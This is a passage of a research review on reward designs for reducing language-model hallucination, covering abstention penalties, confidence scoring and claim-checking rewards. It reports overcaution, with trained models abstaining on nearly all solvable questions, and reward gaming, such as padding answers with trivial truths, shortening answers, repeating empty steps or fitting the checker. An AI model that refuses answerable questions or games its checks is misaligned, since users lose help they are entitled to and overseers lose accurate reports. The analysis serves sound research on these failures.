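Any penalty between about 0.11 and 19 makes it best to answer the 400 questions and abstain on the rest. At 20, the threshold is just over 95%, so the model should abstain on everything. The result also depends on whether the model can tell the two groups apart. If it can't, it has to treat every answer as having a 44% chance of being right, and even a penalty of 1 makes it best to abstain on all 1,000.

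Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, trained separate copies of Qwen3-1.7B on logic puzzles about people who either always lie or always tell the truth, with the penalty L set to 0, 1, 2, 5, 10 and 20. Without a penalty, the model answered almost every puzzle and got about 15% wrong. With a penalty of 1, its error rate fell below 2%, and it abstained on about 60% of the hard puzzles and 10% of the easy ones. With a penalty of 20, it abstained on everything.

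They also trained Qwen3.5-4B on competition mathematics. A penalty of 1 reduced wrong answers from 11.4% to 6.25% of all responses and lowered correct answers by only about one percentage point, to 87.6%. A penalty of 10 reduced wrong answers to 2.75%, but the model abstained 34% of the time and was correct only about 63% of the time. Compared with no penalty, the model lost about three correct answers for each error it avoided, which is worthwhile only if an error does much more harm than an abstention.

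### From ranked refusals to TruthRL

Reinforcement learning from knowledge feedback (RLKF), an early method, used preferences instead of a fixed penalty. *Rejection Improves Reliability* (2024) describes it as a variant of RLHF in which a program builds the comparisons instead of a person. The program uses information about what the model knows and adds refusals to the answers being compared, so the model can learn to refuse questions beyond its knowledge. Rankings show which response is better but have no explicit L, so a designer can't set the threshold directly.

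Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, used GRPO with a penalty of 1. They trained Llama3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on CRAG, a set of factual questions, and tested them on CRAG, HotpotQA, NaturalQuestions (which mostly asks for single facts) and MuSiQue (which requires a model to combine several facts). The models answered each set of questions once from memory and once with retrieved documents. Llama3.3-70B-Instruct checked their answers against reference answers.

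Wei and colleagues compared their method with seven alternatives:

- Prompting left the model untrained but told it to answer "I don't know" when unsure.
- Supervised fine-tuning trained it on the reference answers.
- R-Tuning was the same, except that "I don't know" replaced the reference answer to any question the model had got wrong in all 256 attempts.
- Rejection-sampling fine-tuning (RFT) trained it on its own reasoning that had ended in a correct answer, or in "I don't know" for those same questions.
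- RLHF and RLKF used reward models.
- The last alternative was GRPO with a right-or-wrong reward.

The table shows the results for Llama with retrieved documents, as shares of all questions, averaged over the four benchmarks. The net score, which the paper calls truthfulness, is again correct answers minus wrong ones.

| Method | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 37.7% | 54.1% | 8.2% | −16.4 |
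| Supervised fine-tuning | 41.1% | 58.9% | 0% | −17.8 |
| RFT | 37.7% | 53.5% | 8.8% | −15.8 |
| R-Tuning | 40.1% | 48.8% | 11.1% | −8.7 |
| RLHF | 42.9% | 49.6% | 7.5% | −6.6 |
| RLKF | 37.0% | 35.4% | 27.6% | 1.6 |
| GRPO, right-or-wrong reward | 52.2% | 47.7% | 0.1% | 4.5 |
| TruthRL | 44.4% | 18.8% | 36.8% | 25.6 |

TruthRL's headline claim is 28.9% fewer hallucinations and 21.1% more truthfulness than ordinary reinforcement learning. These figures are percentage-point differences between the last two rows of the table. Wrong answers fell from 47.7% to 18.8%, a relative reduction of about 61%, and the net score rose from 4.5 to 25.6. The gaps were larger for Qwen, and for Llama without documents.

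The penalty also led to fewer correct answers. Accuracy was 7.8 percentage points lower with TruthRL than with the right-or-wrong reward in this comparison, and 10 points lower for Qwen without documents. TruthRL's average accuracy was higher than the untrained model's only for Llama with documents. In the other three comparisons, it was one to four points lower.

TruthRL had the best net score in nearly every comparison, but R-Tuning narrowly beat it on NaturalQuestions and MuSiQue when Qwen answered from memory. On MuSiQue, both models still had negative net scores after TruthRL training, whether or not they were given documents. A model that abstained on every question would have scored zero, so the training had not made them cautious enough for the hardest questions.

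Some of the improvement came from more correct answers rather than more abstentions. Some CRAG questions name the possible answers, as in "Which is larger, A or B?", which makes a model more likely to pick one. On these questions, Llama's wrong answers fell from 39.8% to 16.5%. Its correct answers rose from 49.5% to 68.9%, while its abstentions rose only from 10.7% to 14.6%.

The method also worked on a larger model, Llama3.3-70B. Its average rate of wrong answers fell from 28.6% to 21.0%, while its rate of correct answers stayed at about 51%. On the same benchmarks, OpenAI's GPT-5 gave more wrong answers (28.3%) but also more correct ones (about 65%).

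### Which parts of TruthRL mattered?

Wei and colleagues varied the reward for abstaining while keeping the reward at 1 for a correct answer and −1 for an error. If abstaining earns a, answering has the higher expected reward only when the probability p of being correct is above (1 + a)/2. The table adds this threshold to their results for Llama on CRAG.

| Reward for abstaining | Threshold | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Net score |
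|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% | 30.8 |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% | 37.2 |
| +0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% | 34.7 |

The model abstained more as the threshold rose, as the derivation predicts. Wei and colleagues conclude that a neutral reward of 0 gives the best balance. But their net score also counts abstentions as 0, so it measures the same quantity that the neutral reward trains the model to maximize. If each abstention earned half a point in the test, the model in the last row would score about 51.6, and the model trained with the neutral reward would score 49.2. The best reward therefore depends on how much worse an error is than an abstention for the model's users.

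The TruthRL paper also tested rewards that took account of what the model knew, giving 1 for abstaining on questions that the model had got wrong in all 256 attempts before training. With the right-or-wrong reward, this change cut the average share of wrong answers from 47.7% to 38.3%. But it slightly lowered TruthRL's net score, from 25.6 to 23.2, perhaps because the model's knowledge changed during training while the labels stayed the same. The comparison within each GRPO group always uses the current model's answers.

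Preference optimisation did worse. DPO on a fixed set of preference pairs left 51.1% of answers wrong. Building new pairs from the model's latest answers reduced the error rate to 31.7% by the third round, but it rose to 42.8% in the fourth.

### Excessive refusal

R-Tuning reduced hallucination partly by making models refuse too much. When Qwen answered from memory, R-Tuning gave fewer wrong answers on average than TruthRL (11.3% compared with 12.9%), but also fewer right ones (9.8% compared with 18.6%). On the school-level mathematics problems in GSM8K, a model solved 83.0% and abstained on 0.7% before training. After R-Tuning, it abstained on 91.3%. After TruthRL, which used the same training questions, it abstained on 2.7% and solved 84.6%.

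An unreliable grader can cause the same problem. When Wei and colleagues used a simple rule instead of a language model to check answers during training, TruthRL abstained on about 96% of CRAG questions and got almost none right, probably because the rule rejected correct answers with unexpected wording. If most correct answers earn −1, abstaining becomes the best response even to questions the model can answer.

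*KnowRL* (2025) combines a reward for refusing with a check on the facts in the model's reasoning. It reports more refusals on SimpleQA and a Chinese version of the test, and a rise in accuracy from 29.33% to 34.00% on AIME, a mathematics competition, for a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026), which tried to reproduce the method, gives the basic reward as 2 for a correct answer, 1 for a refusal and −1 for an error. If the model's chance of being right is p, answering has an expected reward of 3p − 1, which is higher than the reward for refusing only when p is above two-thirds.

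With this reward, the model refused almost always or almost never, depending on other training settings. Without supervised fine-tuning first, the refusal rate rose from 7.2% in the first fifth of training to 96.8% in the last. With supervised fine-tuning and the paper's learning rate (the size of each training step), it stayed at about 0.2% throughout. The learning rate in the released code was ten times higher and led to mass refusal even after supervised fine-tuning. Fixing an error in the fact check didn't prevent this refusal.

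The model that hardly ever refused had an average reward of about −0.64, much less than it could have earned by refusing. It may have had too few refusals to learn from. If 0.2% of responses are refusals, only about one in 60 groups of eight responses contains a refusal. Training with a reward that has a sensible threshold therefore may not produce a model that follows it. The released *KnowRL* model did improve in the reproduction, scoring 5.71 on SimpleQA compared with 2.00 for the original model.

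Researchers can measure excessive refusal by counting the correct answers that training turns into abstentions, as Altinisik and colleagues did for VeriFY, or by reporting abstention rates separately by difficulty. Mohamadi and colleagues reported rates by difficulty throughout training. With a penalty of 10, the abstention rate on easy puzzles jumped to 97% before falling back to 10%, while the rate on hard puzzles stayed above 95%. Stopping training at the peak would have produced a model that abstained on almost every puzzle.

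Asking a model again can also show whether it needed to abstain. When the puzzle model with a penalty of 1 abstained, Mohamadi and colleagues gave it the same puzzle again and let it reason differently. Its accuracy rose from 77.5% to 92.5%, so it had been abstaining on many puzzles it could solve. Retrying recovered those answers but took extra computing time.

### Rewards for stated confidence

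A model can also give an answer together with a number for how confident it is. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained a model to do this with the reward

R = a − (q − a)²

where a is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong, and q is the stated confidence between 0 and 1. The squared term is the Brier score, a measure that forecasters use. A confident error costs the most. A wrong answer with a confidence of 0.9 earns −0.81, while the same answer with a confidence of 0.1 earns −0.01.

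The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means that the best expected score comes from stating one's true probability of being right. If an answer has probability p of being correct, the expected Brier score is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The stated confidence, q, affects the expected reward only through the penalty (q − p)², which is smallest when q equals p. If p is 0.7, the expected reward is 0.49 when the model states 70%, 0.45 when it states 50% and 0.40 when it states 100%.

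Many natural-looking penalties don't have this property. If the penalty were the absolute difference between q and a, a model with a 70% chance of being right would lose 0.42 on average by stating 70% but only 0.30 by stating 100%, so it would learn to overstate its confidence.

The reward also has to encourage correct answers. A model trained only on the Brier score could get a perfect result by giving an answer it knows is wrong and stating 0% confidence. With the extra point for a correct answer, a model that accurately states its probability p of being correct has an expected reward of p², so it does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

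Some other proper scoring rules, such as the logarithmic score, can give a deliberately wrong answer a higher reward than an honest one. If q is the stated confidence, the logarithmic penalty is −log q for a correct answer and −log(1 − q) for a wrong one, and it can grow without limit. An answer that has a 50% chance of being right and states 50% confidence has an expected reward of 0.5 − 0.69, or −0.19. A deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence earns 0. The Brier penalty never exceeds 1, so the reward for correctness can outweigh it.

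Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA questions with accompanying paragraphs, some of which lacked the information needed to answer them. The calibration error in the table is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy.

| Training | Accuracy, HotpotQA | Calibration error, HotpotQA | Accuracy, six other tests | Calibration error, six other tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
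| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| With the Brier score | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

Training with the Brier score almost eliminated calibration error on HotpotQA and barely affected accuracy. It also halved the error on the other tests, although the model's confidence there was still off by 21 percentage points on average. Instructions helped much less. Asking the model trained with the right-or-wrong reward to analyse its uncertainty reduced its calibration error on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34.

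This model still answers every question, so it gave about as many wrong answers as the model trained with the right-or-wrong reward. An answer marked "10% confident" carries a warning, and Kim and colleagues would not count it as a hallucination. But the warning helps only if the reader pays attention to it. Kalai and colleagues also point out that a model that is always wrong and always states 0% confidence would have no calibration error.

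If a model reports its confidence accurately, a developer can choose the confidence threshold after training, for example by hiding answers below 75% in a medical product and below 50% in a quiz. However, when Mohamadi and colleagues compared this approach on competition mathematics with training a model directly to abstain, direct training scored higher whenever errors carried a penalty.

### Stating the scoring rule in the question

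Kalai and colleagues propose changing how benchmarks score models, since developers are unlikely to adopt a method that lowers their headline results. They would add the scoring rule to each question, which they call an open rubric. For example, they might state that a correct answer earns 1 point and an error loses 1, so the model should abstain if it is less than 50% sure. Existing benchmarks could keep their questions and use several penalties, including zero. When the penalty is zero, they would tell the model to make its best guess.

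They tested the idea on four models with SimpleQA's 4,326 questions. They also tested a simple check to reduce hallucination, in which a model answers twice and then judges whether its answers match. If they match, the user gets the first answer. Otherwise, the model abstains. The table shows average scores per question, first without this check and then with it.

| | Rule not stated, L = 0 | Rule not stated, L = 1 | Rule stated, L = 0 | Rule stated, L = 1 |
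|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The check lowered every model's ordinary accuracy, shown in the first column, even though it cut GPT-5's wrong answers from about 44% of questions to 14%. When the question stated the rule, the check improved every score, including those with penalties of 3 and 9.

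With no penalty, the model was instructed to guess, so abstaining made no sense. Kalai and colleagues replaced the check with a step in which the model picked the better of its two answers. The small gains in the third column come from that step rather than from abstaining.

The figures also show that models respond to the rule without new training. With a penalty of 1 and no check, stating the rule raised Grok 4's score from 0.02 to 0.22. But all four models remained overconfident. With penalties of 3 and 9, their scores without the check were negative, so they would have done better by abstaining on every question.

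Open rubrics, which tell a model how its answers will be scored, offer another way to measure excessive refusal. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini abstained on 63.2% of the questions when given no scoring rule, but on only 1.5% when told that wrong answers carried no penalty. Its correct answers rose from 16.0% to 21.8%, and its wrong ones from 20.8% to 76.7%. Fewer than one in ten of the extra answers were correct, so most of its abstentions had been sensible.

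Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that real users rarely say how confident they want a model to be. A model might do well on open rubrics and still guess in ordinary conversation. Similarly, Wang, Yang and colleagues found that a model stopped abstaining on unanswerable questions when the prompt no longer included an instruction to abstain. Scoring answers only as correct, wrong or abstained also leaves no room for a hedged answer such as "I would guess 1912", which may be the most useful response.

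A stated penalty may also have little effect. Mohamadi and colleagues told 11 leading models about penalties of 1 to 100 on GSM8K and on medical and graduate-level science questions. The models typically abstained less than 1% of the time and still got more than 10% of the answers wrong. SimpleQA tests recall of obscure facts, and a model may recognise more easily that it can't recall a fact than that it has made a mistake in reasoning.

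Training on stated penalties might make models more responsive to them. Mohamadi and colleagues trained a single model on prompts that stated different penalties. It abstained only slightly more as the stated penalty rose, and it did not match the separate models they had trained for each penalty.

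## Can a reward check every claim in a long answer?

A short answer is correct, wrong or an abstention, so one check is enough to reward it. A biography or a medical explanation can contain dozens of claims, some true and some false. Developers can still build a reward by splitting the answer into claims, checking each one and combining the verdicts. Models trained this way make fewer unsupported claims, but often because they write less. Several newer methods therefore also reward the model for giving the information the user needs.

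### From claims to a reward

Suppose a model writes this short biography:

> Marie Curie was born in Warsaw in 1867. She won Nobel Prizes in physics and chemistry, taught at Oxford and preferred tea to coffee.

A language model splits the answer into claims that make sense on their own, replacing "she" with "Marie Curie", for example. It removes repeated claims and skips sentences that state no facts. A checking model then compares each claim with a source, such as an encyclopedia article, or searches for evidence.

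| Claim | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Marie Curie was born in Warsaw | Supported |
| Marie Curie was born in 1867 | Supported |
| Marie Curie won a Nobel Prize in physics | Supported |
| Marie Curie won a Nobel Prize in chemistry | Supported |
| Marie Curie taught at Oxford | Refuted (she taught in Paris) |
| Marie Curie preferred tea to coffee | Uncertain |

The simplest reward is the share of supported claims, here 4 out of 6, or 0.67. A stricter rule gives 1 if every claim is supported and 0 otherwise, so this biography would score 0. GRPO can use either score directly, and preference optimisation can use either to decide which answer in a pair is better. If another version places Curie in Paris and leaves out the tea, all five of its claims are supported, and training makes that version more likely relative to the first.

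Researchers first used this procedure to test models, as in FActScore (2023). In the same year, *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues) proposed using factuality scores for training. The method ranks answers by factuality and penalises the less factual ones, according to *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning* (Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues, 2026). *FLAME* (Lin, Gao and colleagues, 2024) has separate rewards for factuality and for following instructions, and trains the model in several stages. Both methods rely on an extra reward model or checker.

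### Preference pairs that favour a false answer

Chaduvula and colleagues give an example in which people comparing answers about the capital of Australia may prefer a sentence confidently saying it is Sydney to a plain "Canberra". Standard DPO would then train the model to give the false answer.

The F-DPO method labels each answer 0 if it is factual and 1 if it is hallucinated. This takes less work than checking each claim but is much coarser, since the Curie biography would get the same label as one with no true claims. If the preferred answer is hallucinated and the rejected one is factual, F-DPO swaps them.

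It also changes the DPO loss. Write y₊ for the better answer and y₋ for the worse one. As before, π is the model in training and π₀ is the starting model. DPO measures how far training has moved the model towards the better answer:

m = log(π(y₊)/π₀(y₊)) − log(π(y₋)/π₀(y₋))

F-DPO then minimises

−log σ(β(m − λΔh))

where σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β controls how sensitive the loss is to m. Δh is 1 if only the worse answer is hallucinated and 0 otherwise. When Δh is 0, this is the standard DPO loss.

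The main experiments used a λ of 100, so F-DPO kept pushing the two answers apart long after standard DPO would have nearly stopped. For example, if β is 0.1 and m has reached 50, standard DPO pushes with less than 1% of its full strength, while F-DPO still pushes with more than 99%.

Chaduvula and colleagues built 45,000 training pairs from an existing preference dataset, using GPT-4o-mini to label the answers. They also had a language model insert errors into factual answers to create more hallucinated ones. The table shows the share of test answers that GPT-4o-mini scored below 5 out of 10 for factuality.

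| Model | Before training | Standard DPO | F-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 7.2% | 8.0% | 0.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 42.4% | 30.2% | 8.4% |
| Qwen2-7B | 18.2% | 23.8% | 8.2% |
| Llama-3-8B | 25.8% | 29.0% | 15.4% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 43.2% | 40.0% | 30.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 7.2% | 9.2% | 6.8% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 9.8% | 14.2% | 11.6% |

Standard DPO made five of the seven models hallucinate more. All seven hallucinated less with F-DPO than with standard DPO, although Gemma-2-2B still hallucinated more than before training. The change to the loss mattered more than the swapping. For Qwen3-8B, swapping alone lowered the hallucination rate from 30.2% under standard DPO to 28.0%, while the new loss alone lowered it to 15.0%.

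GPT-4o-mini both labelled the training data and scored the test answers, so some of the improvement may reflect GPT-4o-mini's particular errors, though its scores had a correlation of 0.8 with human ratings on a sample. TruthfulQA provides more independent evidence because it has its own reference answers. Qwen2.5-14B chose the true option on 58.5% of TruthfulQA questions after F-DPO, compared with 50.0% before training and 47.2% after standard DPO.

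### How a model can game the reward

F-DPO trains on a fixed set of answers. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) uses online reinforcement learning, which scores new answers that the model writes during training. The reward combines the share of supported claims, the number of supported claims, and whether a judge prefers the answer to a reference answer.

A reward based only on the share of supported claims would be easy to game. The table compares three hypothetical answers, first by that share alone and then with a bonus for detail of 0.1 · log(1 + F), where F is the number of supported claims.

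| Answer | Supported claims | Share | Share plus bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 2 of 2 | 1.00 | 1.11 |
| Rich | 9 of 10 | 0.90 | 1.13 |
| Rich, padded with ten trivial truths | 19 of 20 | 0.95 | 1.25 |

If the reward is only the share of claims that are true, the short answer scores higher, even though the rich one gives the reader seven more true claims. The bonus puts the rich answer ahead of the short one, but a model can score higher still by padding its answer with statements such as "Marie Curie was a person". If a judge's preference added 0.1 to the rich answer's reward, its total would be 1.23, still less than the padded answer's.

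In *From Refuse to Richness*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B with a reward of 1 if an answer had no unsupported sentence and 0 otherwise. On FACTS Grounding, where models answer from a supplied document, the share of fully supported answers rose from 43.7% to 81.3%, but the average number of factual sentences fell from 9.5 to 4.6. If errors in different sentences were independent, this drop alone would have raised the share of fully supported answers to about 67%. More than half of the improvement could therefore come from writing fewer factual sentences.

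With DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, answers became sharply shorter within a few training steps. Wang and colleagues had to add a penalty for very short answers.

They also adapted Chen and colleagues' reward, keeping the bonus for detail and the judge's preference but replacing the share of supported claims with the all-or-nothing rule. Averaged over four tests, the percentage of the DeepSeek model's answers that were fully supported rose from 20.6% to 49.6%, while its factual sentences fell from 19.4 to 8.9 per answer. The bonus was too small to keep the model from writing less. This doesn't directly test the original method, because the all-or-nothing rule lowers the reward for a long answer with one error much more than scoring by the share of supported claims does.

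### Rewarding coverage

Counting an answer's true claims doesn't measure whether it includes the right ones. Wang and colleagues therefore gave every question its own rubric, a checklist of information a good answer should include. Two language models each wrote a rubric, and a third merged them. The rubric for a question about Curie might have four required points (her birth, her Nobel Prizes, her discovery of radium and polonium, and her career in Paris) and two optional ones.

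The coverage score C is 0.8 times the share of required points covered. An answer that covers all of them can score up to 0.2 more for optional points. The first Curie biography covers two of the four required points, so its C is 0.4. True but trivial claims don't raise C because they aren't among the listed points.

Their most balanced reward was

R = 0.5G + 0.4C + 0.1P

where G is 1 if the answer has no unsupported sentence and 0 otherwise, and P is 1 if a judge prefers the answer to one from the original model. The table gives the results for Qwen3-4B. Its first three columns of figures are averages over four factuality tests. CL-bench tests whether a model can use information in its prompt, and the creative writing score is the share of comparisons the model won against a fixed opponent.

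| Reward | Fully supported answers | Coverage | Factual sentences | CL-bench | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.4% | 45.9% | 16.0 | 12.6% | 20.8% |
| Support only | 41.2% | 33.4% | 11.7 | 9.0% | 10.8% |
| Support, detail and preference | 30.8% | 41.8% | 19.9 | 13.1% | 20.6% |
| Support, coverage and preference | 27.3% | 49.9% | 24.9 | 13.6% | 29.2% |
| Coverage only | 9.7% | 54.6% | 36.0 | 15.9% | 37.6% |

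Rewarding support alone made the model worse at both tasks outside its training, while rewarding coverage alone produced long answers that almost always contained an unsupported sentence. The balanced reward improved every measure on Qwen, but it raised full support by less than a third as much as the support-only reward did. On the DeepSeek model, it improved every measure except answer length, which fell slightly.

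The balanced reward is still strict. A fully supported answer earns at least 0.5, and an answer with an unsupported sentence earns at most 0.5. A single true sentence about Curie's Nobel Prizes would earn at least 0.58, more than a complete biography with one mistake. Coverage matters mainly when all the sampled answers contain an error. The model would then learn nothing from the support-only reward, but with the balanced reward it learns to prefer the more complete answers.

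### Weighting claims and delaying the penalty

*Baichuan-M3* (Baichuan-M3 Team, 2026) describes a medical model with 235 billion parameters, far larger than the others in this section. Its developers found that once an earlier model met the common criteria in a medical rubric, it tried to gain a few more points by adding rare clinical details, which increased the risk of hallucination. They therefore added a penalty for unsupported claims:

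R_fact = −(Σ wₖIₖ) / (Σ wₖ)

Here Iₖ is 1 if claim k is refuted or uncertain and 0 if it is supported, and wₖ is the claim's weight. The system first merges claims that mean nearly the same thing. Suppose an answer makes one false claim and states one true claim in four different ways. A simple count gives a failure rate of 1 in 5, but after merging it is 1 in 2 (with equal weights), so repeating the true claim doesn't lower the failure rate.

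The weight is meant to make errors in the main diagnosis count more than errors in minor remarks. A claim's weight is its highest similarity in meaning to any sentence in the answer. But a trivial truth stated in its own sentence closely matches that sentence, so it could also get a high weight. The formula seems better at preventing repetition than at keeping a model from padding its answer with different trivial truths.

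The penalty also depends on how well the answer does its medical task:

R = R_task + g(R_task) · R_fact

The factor g rises smoothly from almost 0 at a task reward of 0.75 to 0.5 at 0.85 and almost 1 at 0.95. Weak answers therefore receive little penalty, so the model can improve its medical reasoning before unsupported claims reduce its reward much. A fixed penalty reduced hallucination by a similar amount but severely lowered the model's score on HealthBench, a medical test.

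As a side effect, the formula can give the model a higher total reward for doing the medical task slightly worse. For example, if 30% of an answer's weighted claims fail, the total reward is about 0.78 at a task reward of 0.80 but 0.62 at 0.90. The problem can arise whenever more than 8% of the weighted claims fail.

The results are nonetheless good:

| | HealthBench score | Refuted claims | Uncertain claims |
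|---|---|---|---|
| Baichuan-M3 without the factuality reward | 66.2 | 4.68% | 3.64% |
| Baichuan-M3 with it | 65.1 | 2.45% | 2.07% |
| GPT-5.2 at its high reasoning setting | 63.3 | 2.37% | 2.78% |

The factuality reward roughly halved the share of refuted claims and lowered the model's HealthBench score by about one point. The model may partly have learned to satisfy the checking procedure, because the test used the same procedure as training, although with a stronger model to extract the claims and with live searches.

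The team also compared the model's claims with its apparent internal knowledge. Of the refuted claims that remained after training, 44.9% matched that knowledge, a higher share than before. The other 55.1% at least partly conflicted with it, although the team concludes that the remaining errors are mostly "honest".

### Keeping creative writing

In *HARPO*, Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained models to write both stories, which need invention, and summaries, which should contain none. Their judge, a version of Qwen3-4B, marks any hallucinated passages in the model's output. If it finds none, the output earns 1 plus a reward for writing quality. Otherwise, the output earns no writing reward and loses points in proportion to the share of hallucinated text. Good writing therefore can't make up for a false claim that the judge catches.

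Creative writing also falls from 95% of the examples at the start of training to 5% at the end. The table compares HARPO with simpler training on Qwen3-4B.

| Reward | Hallucinated summaries | Hallucinated answers | Creative writing | Other difficult prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.34% | 3.29% | 17.0% | 11.2% |
| Faithfulness only | 0.72% | 0.98% | 9.7% | 5.3% |
| Writing only | 24.31% | 2.66% | 43.4% | 11.5% |
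| Average of both | 3.73% | 0.90% | 28.8% | 5.6% |
| HARPO | 1.08% | 1.02% | 27.5% | 12.4% |

The order of the tasks seems to explain much of HARPO's advantage over the averaged reward. When Yu and colleagues kept HARPO's reward but mixed the tasks at random, 4.09% of summaries were hallucinated, slightly more than with the averaged reward. When they reversed the order, the rate was 9.64%. Li, Zhou and colleagues, by contrast, put creative writing last.

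These hallucination rates are probably too low. The same judge supplied the reward and measured these rates, and on a separate test with human labels it missed 39% of hallucinated summaries. Training favours whatever the judge accepts, so the errors that remain are likely to be the kind it misses. Yu and colleagues ran each experiment only once, so small differences in the table may be due to chance.

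### False steps behind correct answers

Reasoning models also make claims in their reasoning before they answer. Suppose a passage reports that a flood closed a factory in 2005. A model asked for the year reasons that a strike closed the factory in 2005 and answers "2005". A reward based only on whether the final answer is correct makes the whole response more likely, including the false claim about the strike. If a user later asks why the factory closed, the model may give the false reason.

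Nie and colleagues found that such steps are common in small models. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B gave faithful answers to 67.4% of questions about news articles, but only 6% of its chains of thought were free of unfaithful sentences. Only 39% of the chains had no errors even in the sentences that mattered most to the answer.

The researchers then took correct answers whose reasoning contained a false step and had GPT-5.2 write five new questions about that step for each case. They kept only the question that caused the most errors. The tested model answered 59% of these unfaithfully, but this figure overstates the danger because of how the questions were selected.

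FaithRL, a method by Nie and colleagues, scores each sentence of the reasoning, as FSPO had already done, and adds a second attempt. A small checking model compares each sentence with the passage. If the final answer is correct, faithful sentences get 1 and unfaithful ones get −1. If the answer is wrong, the whole response gets −1. When the checker finds an unfaithful sentence, the model tries again from the last faithful sentence. In the factory example, the two attempts would share everything before the strike, so any difference in their rewards would come from what followed.

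Models can also game step rewards. The model learned to write correct steps that added nothing, so Nie and colleagues reduced the reward for sentences that closely resembled earlier ones. The table averages their results for the 1.5-billion-parameter model over five sets of questions with passages. The right-hand column shows how closely the wording of the answers matches the reference answers.

| Training | Faithful answers | Match with reference answers |
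|---|---|---|
| None | 66.2% | 44.9 |
| GRPO, final answer only | 77.3% | 38.7 |
| FaithRL without second attempts | 67.2% | 54.3 |
| FaithRL | 79.8% | 62.3 |

Without second attempts, the step rewards barely improved faithfulness, so most of that gain seems to come from comparing two continuations of the same reasoning. On the news questions, the full method also reduced the share of unfaithful sentences behind correct answers from 21.0% to 7.5%. This test used a different model as judge than the one that supplied the reward, which makes the result more convincing. Qwen3-1.7B, which already gave faithful answers 90.1% of the time, improved by only 1.3 points.

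This method needs a passage to check against. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Error from Known Fact*, tried to find false steps without one. They examined wrong answers by two versions of Qwen3-4B and turned the false claim in the reasoning into a separate question. In nearly 70% of the hallucinated cases, the model answered this question correctly, even though it had gotten the same fact wrong while reasoning.

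If a model knows a fact, its other attempts at the same question will often state it correctly. Hu and colleagues therefore have the model compare each step of an answer with the other attempts. A step scores 1 if another attempt supports it, −1 if another attempt contradicts it and 0 otherwise, with more weight on attempts that reached the correct answer. GRPO then favours the more consistent steps. In the factory example, several attempts that mention the flood would count against the one that mentions a strike. But if the model blames a strike in every attempt, the method will reinforce the mistake.

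One paper reports that its method improved on the baseline by 1.8% on a mix of mathematics and hallucination tests. The benefit for hallucination is less clear. With Qwen3-4B-Base, the method scored 52.4% on HaluEval, compared with 51.1% for ordinary GRPO and 54.3% for FSPO. Its largest advantage was on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, where it scored 43.3% and GRPO scored 26.7%.

### When the checker is wrong

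All these rewards depend on models that make mistakes. The small model that extracted claims for *Baichuan-M3* found only 72.8% of the claims that GPT-5 found in the same answers, and the reward does not penalize false claims that the small model misses.

Checkers also give different verdicts on the claims they do check. Wang and colleagues used two judges to test biographies that their DeepSeek model wrote from memory after training with the detail bonus. One judge found 15.6% of the biographies free of unsupported sentences, and the other found 41.4%.

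Xie, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *FARCA*, try to limit the damage from such mistakes. They split each reasoning step into separate facts, because one sentence can contain both a true fact and a false one, and trace each fact to the words that express it. To estimate whether a verdict is reliable, they remove the most relevant evidence and check the fact again. If the score barely changes, the checker may not have relied on the evidence at all. The words that express the fact then receive the advantage

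(1 − w)A + w · r · |A|

where A is the response's ordinary GRPO advantage, r runs from −1 for an unsupported fact to 1 for a supported one, and w is the estimated reliability. Suppose A is 1.5 and r is −0.8. With a reliability of 0.9, the advantage becomes −0.93, so training makes the false words less likely. With a reliability of 0.1, it stays positive at 1.23.

Xie and colleagues report that this made models more factual while preserving their general reasoning. However, the reliability estimate may work better for true facts than for false ones. If a model invents a detail that is not in the evidence, the support score will probably be low both before and after the evidence is removed. The method would then treat a correct verdict as unreliable and hardly penalise the invention.

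Checking claims by search also takes a lot of resources because one round of training can produce thousands of them. The Baichuan team stored earlier verdicts and reused them for claims with the same or nearly the same meaning, which cut searches by about 85%. But this method can treat two claims as the same when they differ in one important detail, such as the dose of a drug. Nie and colleagues avoided searches by using passages and a small checker. Training Qwen3-1.7B this way took 29 hours of GPU time, compared with 36 for ordinary GRPO, because the model wrote much shorter responses.

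Apart from Baichuan-M3, the models in these experiments had at most 14 billion parameters, and many of the tests supplied a source text. Results for answers from memory are less encouraging. When Qwen3-4B wrote biographies without a source, about 10% were fully supported before training and fewer than 1% afterwards, whichever reward Wang and colleagues used. Coverage also fell, from about 39% to under 5%, even when it was the only thing rewarded. Because the drop was so uniform across rewards, they may have tested the original model under different conditions. They attribute the low scores to gaps in the model's knowledge of the people it wrote about, which their training did not fill.
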